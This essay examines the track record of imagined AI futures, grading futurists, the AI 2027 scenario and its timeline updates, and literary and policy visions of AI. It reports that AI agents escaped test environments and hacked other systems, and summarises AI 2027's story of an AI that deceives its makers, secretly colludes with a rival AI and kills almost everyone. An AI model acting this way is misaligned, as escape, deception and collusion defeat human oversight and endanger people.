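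Some of these systems have also done things that would have sounded like science fiction. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters summary (December 2026) of a Bloomberg report on European plans to investigate the two companies. A war planner who proposed this scenario in 2020 would have had to assume an AI that could work through a long series of technical steps on its own, and a colleague could have cited the rule to reject it.

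This record counts against one part of the rule, the exclusion of anything that needs a method nobody has invented yet. Researchers in this field invent new methods every few years, so a scenario set six years ahead that contains none is itself unlikely. The record does not count against the rest of the list. AI got this far without a singularity, and developers relied heavily on buying more chips, which doesn't require any single chip to improve faster than before. Montgomery and Nelson's warning about slow adoption also stands, because METR tests what models can do, not what armies or ministries manage to do with them. Nor did Montgomery and Nelson claim that AI would be harmless. In the same report, they called an AI that deliberately seizes power or harms people a more likely danger than the famous one that destroys humanity while making paperclips.

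One failure also can't show that the rule does badly overall. Suppose planners used it to reject 100 scenarios in 2020, and three of those have since come true. The rule would have been right 97 times and saved a lot of work, but those three might have mattered more than all the scenarios the planners kept. Nobody has made such a count. To make one, a researcher would have to collect the AI scenarios proposed around 2020, ask judges who don't know the outcomes to apply the rule, and see which ones it rejected.

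Hopster's demand for positive support would probably have served planners better in this case. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that language models improved in a regular way as developers gave them more data and computing power. Planners couldn't have used this measured mechanism to predict that agents would be breaking out of test environments by 2026, but it was a good reason to keep at least one scenario in which language models became far more capable. A premise about robots with human emotions had no comparable support.

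The rule also now gives different answers depending on whether planners start from AI's current abilities or from the trend. METR finds that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. A scenario in which AI is still at 27 hours in a year's time changes nothing if planners start from today's abilities, but it is the bigger rewrite if they start from the trend. Nordmann would warn against assuming the trend will continue, and the spelling devices that missed their date are an example of why. A planner who can't say which starting point is right should write one scenario from each and record what would have to happen, and by when, for either to be wrong.

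## How accurate have imagined AI futures been?

It is hard to say how accurate imagined futures have been, because few of their writers recorded in advance what would prove them wrong. Isaac Asimov came unusually close to doing so in "Everest", a short story implying that no climber would ever reach the mountain's summit. It appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so. According to the magazine Big Issue, Asimov told this anecdote when denying that he had any gift of prophecy. However, "Everest" was fiction, and nobody had asked him for a forecast.

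Most imagined futures are much vaguer. In 1964 Arthur C. Clarke told the BBC that "one day we may have brain surgeons in Edinburgh" operating on patients in New Zealand. Surgeons have since operated by remote control, and people remember this as a correct prediction. But Clarke couldn't have been wrong, because he set no deadline and said only that it "may" happen.

People also remember hits and forget misses. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, points out that someone who gets 20 predictions right out of 500 has a hit rate of 4 per cent. If that person publishes only the 20, they will seem remarkably accurate.

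Even a fairly calculated hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Suppose one forecaster makes 20 predictions that informed people think are each 90 per cent likely, and gets 17 right. Another makes 20 that informed people think are each 10 per cent likely, and gets six right. The first forecaster's hit rate is 85 per cent, slightly below the 90 per cent expected. The second's is only 30 per cent, but that is three times the 10 per cent expected.

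### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century: Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics kept replying that past futurists had failed. He wanted to know whether people who think seriously about the distant future are usually wrong. He wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that he chose these three because they were famous for entertaining people, so he wasn't selecting writers whose predictions had come true.

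Arb's staff collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, about a third of their non-fiction, and extracted hundreds of predictions. They judged whether each had come true and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Karnofsky concentrated on predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent.

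Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Heinlein's correct predictions were often easy ones, such as that nobody would travel through time. He also predicted in one place that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that we would have conquered it, so one prediction had to be right and the other wrong.

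Arb offered readers $5 for each correction they persuaded it to make, and the resulting arguments show how much a prediction's rating depends on interpretation. Heinlein had predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first counted this as correct because of autopilots, then agreed with a reader to call it ambiguous, though the reader thought it was wrong. They also disagreed about Heinlein's 1949 claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Arb took him to mean cheap trips for ordinary customers, while the reader thought he meant that governments could have it if they paid.

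Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was "mediocre" but not hopeless, and that forecasters who work much harder should do better. The claim about forecasters is plausible, but he didn't test it. One commenter argued that respectable institutions might do worse, because their staff try to look respectable rather than be right. Arb's study also left out the writers' fiction, such as Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), in which a character has to visit a specialist library to identify a star by its catalogue number. Nobody knows how often their stories would have passed Arb's test.

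### Two verdicts on Ray Kurzweil

Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them by their results, and he reached a much harsher conclusion. Of those who were specific enough to score, the business writer Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 per cent accuracy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Luu left out Kaku's many statements that something "may" happen.

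Kurzweil's admirers put his accuracy at 86 per cent. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two out. Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and arrived at 7 per cent. Karnofsky, whose view falls between the two, relied on volunteers who had sorted Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 into true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false and false. He counted the weakly true ones as hits and judged the record "mediocre" to "fine". Luu objects that a weakly true prediction is false as written.

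The stricter standard is better for anyone who has to act by a certain date, because a hospital can't use a cure that arrives ten years late. Karnofsky was asking whether futurists are worth listening to at all, and for that question it makes sense to give some credit for getting the direction right. But generous grading can hide a faulty method. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that we were adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years we would be adding more than a year. Luu found that the actual yearly gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it wasn't speeding up.

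Luu thinks the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about, while the better ones knew their fields well and studied their own mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge, one of the better forecasters, got about half of nine predictions about computing right. Luu's explanation agrees with Philip Tetlock's finding that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. But Luu's evidence is weaker, because he picked the successful forecasters from memory and graded the predictions himself.

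The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in the review, and reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bets against people who make extravagant claims. Luu observes that someone who forecasts this way will never predict a big change until it is almost certain. A government that wants early warning of such changes would learn more from a bolder forecaster with a worse record.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

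In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that describes the world year by year from 2022. He tried to make each year follow believably from the one before. Kokotajlo and colleagues later claimed that its main successes were predicting that language models would reason in written steps, that developers would use more computing power on each answer, that the United States would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on training a single model.

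These would rate highly on Arb's scale of difficulty, since few people expected any of them in 2021. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the four examples after the fact. They admit that he "got many things wrong" but don't list the mistakes beside the successes. They do direct readers to a separate evaluation, which they summarise by saying that his predictions have held up well. He also expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into a few rival political territories, but it hasn't divided nearly that much. So his predictions were more accurate about how engineers would build AI than about its effects on public life.

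### The story of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors on 3 April 2025. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme, Thomas Larsen had founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The fourth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. More than 100 people commented.

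The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 it sells unreliable AI agents as personal assistants and builds the world's largest data centres. It then uses its AI to speed up its own research, so that each model helps build the next. China gathers its researchers and chips into one national effort, and early in 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By March OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and by September its newest model, Agent-4, outperforms the best human AI researchers. Agent-4 has its own goals, and OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that it is deceiving them. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

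The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee continues because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and this successor wins the government's trust and makes a secret bargain with China's AI. Robots build a vast new economy, and in 2030 the machines kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and has the researchers build new models whose reasoning people can read. The United States develops a superintelligence that obeys its makers and reaches an agreement with China. Most people become rich, but a small group of executives and officials holds enormous power.

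The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They said they were not recommending either ending and that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go.

### The most likely year

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected artificial general intelligence by 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

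| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 18% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 45% |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year for the breakthrough, but the chance of it arriving by the end of that year is only 23 per cent. The cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent in 2030, the median year. If 2027 passed without the breakthrough, that would count little against the forecast.

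The misunderstanding was partly the authors' fault. A story has to happen on particular dates, so it can show the most likely year but not, in this example, the 77 per cent chance that the event comes later or never. Policymakers who heard only the title would have prepared for the wrong forecast.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most technical criticism concerns how the team chose its dates. They relied heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, and asked when it would be long enough for AI to replace programmers. Their model allowed for the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time. However many doublings there are, the total time in months can't exceed:

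4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. If every doubling took four months instead, there would be only ten in that time, and an hour would become 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. The assumption about acceleration affects the result far more than the measurements do. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this objection at length in 2025.

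The team has since conceded much of the point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be enough to replace programmers, and experts who disagree about acceleration get vastly different dates. The team now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up the work of programmers at leading companies. This is closer to what they want to forecast, but good estimates of the speed-up are hard to get.

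### How fast the story is coming true

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the speed in the story. At that rate, an event 12 months away in the story would take about 18 months. In July, after more data came in, they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
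|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |

The test scores had started at 72 per cent, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Progress on time horizons was 66 per cent as fast as the team's published graph predicted, but that graph contained a mistake. Measured against the curve their model should have produced, progress was 104 per cent as fast as predicted. The second figure is a better test of the model, but the first is fairer to readers, who could see only the graph.

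Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had predicted that AI agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs and make substantial changes to code by themselves. Agents did become more independent, but few people used them through chat, and Lifland and Kokotajlo counted the prediction as right in spirit. Luu would probably grade it less generously. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing every number and reporting results that embarrassed them, but an outsider should repeat the grading. These were also the easiest predictions in the story, because they concerned events less than nine months away.

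### Back to 2027

The team's forecasts moved later after publication and then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company has reached this point when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April he moved his median to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August update moved the team's dates slightly earlier.

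On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The team also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

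Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculated that AI's contribution alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the story. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

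So the original story, written mostly from judgement, may have described this part of the future better than the model the team later built to improve on it. But METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the estimate covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain errors. Test scores and AI-driven speed-up are different things, so the story can be running late on one and early on the other. Nobody can yet score the forecast of a superhuman researcher, and the group has changed its dates so much in a year that it may change them again.

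### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Some critics thought the pace of *AI 2027* absurdly fast, but other forecasters were less accurate because they expected too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world affairs, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

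Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, the largest company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

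Benjamin Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, also graded his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. He gives two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. Suppose a score doubles from 2 per cent to 4 in six months and keeps doubling at that rate. Two years later it will be 64 per cent, but someone who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will predict 12.

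The superforecasters' failure weakens the case for advising officials to start from how often something has happened before. That advice works well for border clashes and elections, but badly when change is accelerating, because past periods then understate how much will change in the next one. However, Todd's evidence is more limited than it looks. All the forecasts cover the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration would make nearly everyone underestimate progress on nearly every question. If progress had stalled instead, the cautious forecasts would have looked accurate and Todd would have reached a different conclusion.

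The choice of forecasts matters just as much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI, had settled five by August 2026 and found only one correct, that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both results can be right, because the most extreme claims by famous people tend to overestimate the pace of progress, while the typical expert on a panel has underestimated it. A minister who hears mostly from famous people could conclude that AI is overhyped.

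### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Eighteen months is a short time to test people who write about the 2040s. Tetlock has one of the few sets of forecasts that cover a long enough period to help. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results.

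Specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders. A plausible explanation is that building a bomb takes years of visible work that specialists know how to spot, whereas a border can change after a sudden political crisis. The researchers also checked how much the result depended on luck. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and it would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

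Tetlock and colleagues call the study modest, with small samples, a crude measure of expertise and hurried participants. They also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. So the study shows that 25-year forecasts are not always worthless, but it gives little reason to trust one about AI, which changes quickly and has no comparable history.

The study also describes a mistake that scenario writers could easily make. If an event has a constant chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

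P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the chance of a catastrophic AI accident is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one is 22 per cent over 25 years and 63 per cent over 100. People often underestimate how quickly such risks build up. Others add the yearly chances, which would make an accident certain within a century.

### Do institutions set the pace?

The sceptics' best case today doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, which could transform society but which we shouldn't treat as a separate, superintelligent species. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explained why it is hard to find a middle ground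 between this view and *AI 2027*.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the technology will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Forecasting when patients will benefit therefore requires forecasting what regulators and hospitals will do, which AI test scores don't measure. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

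Kapoor and colleagues also question the central event in *AI 2027*, AI taking over AI research. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The successes in mathematics fit this view, because people or programs can check a proof step by step. The METR estimate is evidence against it, since AI can apparently speed up a company's research greatly before it can do all of it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, and if reviewers start accepting the papers, their case against *AI 2027* will be much weaker.

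The record so far gives some support to their argument about institutions. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison badly underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who wrote about space colonies, noticed the same pattern in older work. In a passage Luu quotes, he wrote that most futurists had expected too much from social and political change and too little from technology.

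Forecasters can correctly predict how a technology will change but misjudge how people will use it. In 1998 Patrick Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have many of them at home. People bought mobile phones instead, although those spread more slowly than he had expected. In 1970 Alvin Toffler predicted that the faster pace of change would lead companies to replace bureaucracy with loose, temporary teams. Some did, but others used computers to watch their employees more closely than ever.

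Futurists have also misjudged technology. O'Neill tried to correct for his predecessors' underestimates of technical progress, and expected many space colonies by about 2010. Kurzweil expected computers to be built invisibly into our glasses and clothing by the end of the 2000s. Forecasters have expected progress too early in space travel and medicine and, recently, too late in AI, so no single correction would have improved all their forecasts.

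The success on employment is also less impressive than it sounds. Large institutions usually change little in any one year, so someone who predicts little change every year will usually be right but will miss the year when a major change comes. Caplan's bets have the same weakness. No one has a good score for the politics in *AI 2027* either, because Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures cover only test scores, computing power and company finances, and the scenario sets the theft by Chinese spies and the committee's vote in 2027.

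### When accuracy is the wrong test

*AI 2027* should be judged on accuracy because its authors chose that test. A fair assessment would compare its dates and numbers with those from a simple trend line or a panel of experts, and would not fail it for a wrong detail, such as agents that take orders by chat. So far, its forecasts have been better than those of most panels.

A set of exploratory scenarios needs a different test because it doesn't predict which one will happen. Users can check whether events stay within the range the set covers. The slowest of the British government's 2023 AI scenarios failed this test within three years, although nobody had called it likely. A very wide range would pass easily but be of little use to officials, so they should also check whether it was narrow enough to rule anything out.

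Counting correct predictions is a nearly meaningless way to judge a novel. Nobody has built Jack Williamson's humanoids, but the flaw he found in ordering machines to guard people from harm would exist even if nobody ever did. Governments can also cause a scenario to fail as a prediction, whether they ignore a normative scenario such as *AI 2040* or heed a warning and prevent what it describes.

Even in a scenario forecast, accuracy in one part doesn't show that the rest is accurate. *AI 2027* was nearly right about OpenAI's revenue in 2025, which suggests that its authors understood the market for AI. But this is almost no evidence about whether an AI like the scenario's Agent-4 would deceive its makers, which depends on how training shapes an AI's goals. That the early chapters came roughly true is therefore little reason to believe the race ending.

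## How much of an imagined future is a picture of the present?

Some novelists would object to judging their work on accuracy. Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969) takes place on a planet whose people have no fixed sex. They become male or female for a few days each month, so one person can be a mother to one child and a father to another. In her *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness* (1976), Le Guin denied that she was predicting such people or recommending them. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she wrote, and she thought that we are already androgynous in some ways.

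Many critics apply the same idea to every imagined future, including those officials use. If they are right, a minister who reads a scenario set in 2040 is mostly reading about the worries of the year it was written.

### Le Guin, Suvin and Jameson

Le Guin compared writers who extend a single trend into the future with scientists who feed mice huge doses of a food additive. The mice nearly always get cancer, and the writers nearly always arrive at the end of freedom or of life on Earth. She preferred to treat a novel as a thought experiment, which physicists use to describe reality as it is. She joked that people who wanted to know about the twenty-first century could ask the RAND Corporation, because novelists can only tell them "what the weather is now".

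Her own novel is unintended evidence for her view. She set out to question ideas about men and women, yet she followed a habit of her own time and called her androgynous characters "he" throughout. She defended the choice in 1976 but had come to regret it by the late 1980s.

The critic Darko Suvin argued that an invented world can help readers see the real one. In *Estrangement and Cognition*, an essay from the 1970s, Suvin (2014) defines science fiction as the literature of "cognitive estrangement". Estrangement makes familiar arrangements look strange so that people can see the assumptions behind them. Suvin took the idea partly from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who admired how Galileo watched a swinging chandelier as if he had never expected it to swing, and so could work out the rules of its motion. The word "cognitive" separates science fiction from fairy tales. A fairy-tale writer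 who invents a flying carpet disregards gravity, so readers learn nothing about it, whereas a science fiction writer introduces something new and reasons about what would follow. Suvin would not agree that science fiction is only about the present, because he thinks good writers examine reality as well as depict it, and also map possible alternatives.

In *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?* (Jameson, 1982), the literary theorist Fredric Jameson argues that science fiction makes our own time look like the distant past of some other world, and he rejects the usual defence that it gets readers used to rapid change. Someone who has just read about the year 2300 may look at a supermarket and realise that it, too, will one day be history. But Jameson also thinks that science fiction is best at dramatising "our incapacity to imagine the future", and he finds evidence in how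 novels end. Because a novel has to stop even though history doesn't, writers blow up the universe or freeze society into a permanent dictatorship, and Jameson believes that they do so where their own ideas run out.

The two endings of *AI 2027*, in which machines kill almost everyone or a small group holds enormous power, fit this description fairly well. But his claim is hard to test, because an author must build a new society partly from things readers know if they are to understand it, and a critic can always point to those parts as evidence. Older forecasts support the claim only partly. Gerard O'Neill thought that most futurists had expected too much social and political change, which suggests that they could imagine a different society but got it wrong.

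### Robots and the workers of 1920

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* shows how closely a writer can follow the politics of the day. Čapek wrote the play in 1920, three years after the Russian Revolution, in the new state of Czechoslovakia. The country introduced an eight-hour working day in 1918 and faced a general strike in December 1920. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs once owed their lords.

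The managers in the play talk like factory owners of the period. One boasts that a robot can replace two and a half workmen. The general manager, Domin, promises that robots will make goods so cheaply that poverty will disappear and nobody will have to work. Workers who have lost their jobs smash the robots, other people arm the robots against the workers, and governments then buy robots as soldiers. An audience in 1921 would easily have recognised the robots' eventual rebellion as a revolution, since they address a proclamation to the robots of the world, much as Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had addressed the workers.

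Čapek also kept much of 1920 unchanged. A private company sells the robots to anyone who can pay, and rival nations still go to war. Robots have no use for sex, but the factory makes female ones because customers are used to women as servants, shop assistants and typists. Domin gives this explanation and Čapek seems to be making fun of it, so the estrangement is probably deliberate, whereas Le Guin used "he" out of habit.

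A story about the present can stay useful for as long as the conditions it describes last. The play predicted technology badly, since its robots are made of artificial flesh. But its question of who would have an income if machines did all the work is as relevant now as it was in 1920, because most people still live on wages.

The rebellion is less useful. Čapek's robots revolt after a scientist makes them more like people, and they hate their masters as mistreated workers might. Someone who cites *R.U.R.* as evidence that AI will rebel against us is applying a theory of human revolutions to machines. The main modern worry is that developers might accidentally give a powerful AI the wrong goals. That worry doesn't depend on resentment, so the play is hardly evidence for or against it.

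### What large collections of stories have in common

One play can't show that writers in general describe their own time, so researchers have studied larger collections. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) draws on an analysis of almost 100 recent works with AI themes, interviews with technologists and writers, a workshop, and six newly commissioned pairs of stories and essays. The researchers complained that people kept recycling the hopes and fears of older fiction such as *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. But as Finn noted, the recent works were vague about AI systems' ownership and powers.

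Hudson and colleagues found the same confusion in policy, where people also struggle to say where a system begins and ends and how independently it acts. This is good evidence that stories reflect the present, because the writers were vaguest about matters that society hadn't settled either. It also suggests that officials are unlikely to find ready answers in fiction.

For a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mainly from the English-speaking world in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

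| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity or humanity |
| A life free of work | Becoming useless |
| Machines that satisfy every desire | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | Machines turning against their makers |

A hope in one column tends to become the matching fear in the other once people lose control of the machine. *R.U.R.* contains at least two of these pairs, since Domin promises a life free of work and the governments want robot soldiers. Nearly all these hopes are much older than computers. People have wanted servants, long lives and victory in war for thousands of years. Hardly any of the eight entries in the table would help an official predict what a particular system will do.

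In "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), Cave and Dihal argued that people in the English-speaking world mostly picture intelligent machines as white. They discussed humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock photographs, and films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. One of their explanations is that Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional status and power with white people. Another is that white audiences can enjoy a fantasy of life with perfect servants in which people of other races don't appear. A machine has no race, so its appearance must come from the people who design or imagine it.

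Neither article shows how common each theme is. Cave and Dihal didn't draw a random sample, and the article on whiteness relies on well-chosen examples. Commercial choices also affect what reaches the public. A studio that believes audiences like robot uprisings will fund more of them, even if writers keep submitting scripts on other subjects. So these collections show what has circulated widely, which isn't enough to support Jameson's claim that we can't imagine anything else.

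### Planners do it too

Professional planners, like entertainers, base their imagined futures on the present and the recent past. According to the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack. The analysts had lived through the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and one of them, Roberta Wohlstetter, was writing a book about it.

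A planner could defend this choice as a stress test, because bombers and missiles that would survive a surprise attack would probably survive anything else. But planners who spend nine-tenths of their scenarios on one way a war could start get little practice with others. Two years later, the superpowers came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, a confrontation that developed over nearly two weeks, with misunderstandings on both sides.

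*White flag festival*, a scenario by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, is set in 2029, when today's companies still dominate. In it, a new version of ChatGPT helps Tesla's robots look after children, and Huawei sends out software updates that give Beijing control of Russian systems. Familiar names make a scenario easier to follow. Using today's companies is also reasonable over four years, since large companies usually survive that long, but it would be much harder to defend in a scenario about 2050.

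Sean Lawson, who has long studied how Americans talk about cyberattacks, thinks AI companies are repeating an old script. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that the companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and that they expected one within six to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) traces the phrase to a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND adopted it in the 1990s as the name of a planning method and applied it to cyberattacks. In the script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only after the disaster, unless the scenario frightens it into acting first. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

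In one RAND exercise, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He also suspects the companies of using these exercises as marketing aimed at Congress. But he agrees that contingency planning is important and that some war games are serious research.

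His history is a good reason not to treat the exercises themselves as evidence of danger, but a weaker reason to expect the next thirty years to resemble the last thirty. The failed predictions were about human hackers, whereas by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had helped to find thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. A planner can take that change seriously and still question the rest of the script, for example by running an exercise in which the public stays calm, or in which the attackers steal money quietly for months with no dramatic "day after".

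### Visions inside policy documents

Governments also describe the future in documents other than scenarios. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, publicly expressed vision of the society that a technology should or will bring. A vision becomes an imaginary when many people hold it, institutions sustain it, and leaders repeat it in public. It can then affect budgets and laws.

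*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Bareis and Katzenbach examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, compared it with earlier technical revolutions, and concluded that their country needed leadership and new policies. The futures they described differed in culture, politics and economics. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions can lock a country in, because governments that have made large investments and promises then have to justify them.

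The agreement between four such different governments is striking. They may have copied one another, or they may all have noticed something true. The agreement may also come from the choice of documents. A government that considers AI unimportant is unlikely to publish a strategy for it, so anyone who studies AI strategies will find governments that think AI matters a great deal. The more useful finding is that the governments didn't discuss whether to build AI, a question nobody in a ministry needs to ask once a minister has called the technology inevitable.

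Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligence will kill everyone; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed technology up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised people today. They conclude that all three camps treat the path of technology as fixed, and so leave governments with too few options. But two of the manifestos contradict this. MIRI calls for an international halt or strict limits, which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI, and DAIR thinks that communities can refuse harmful systems. Because the comparison uses only one text per camp, it shows what each author values better than it shows what whole movements believe.

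### Why good futures are hard to describe

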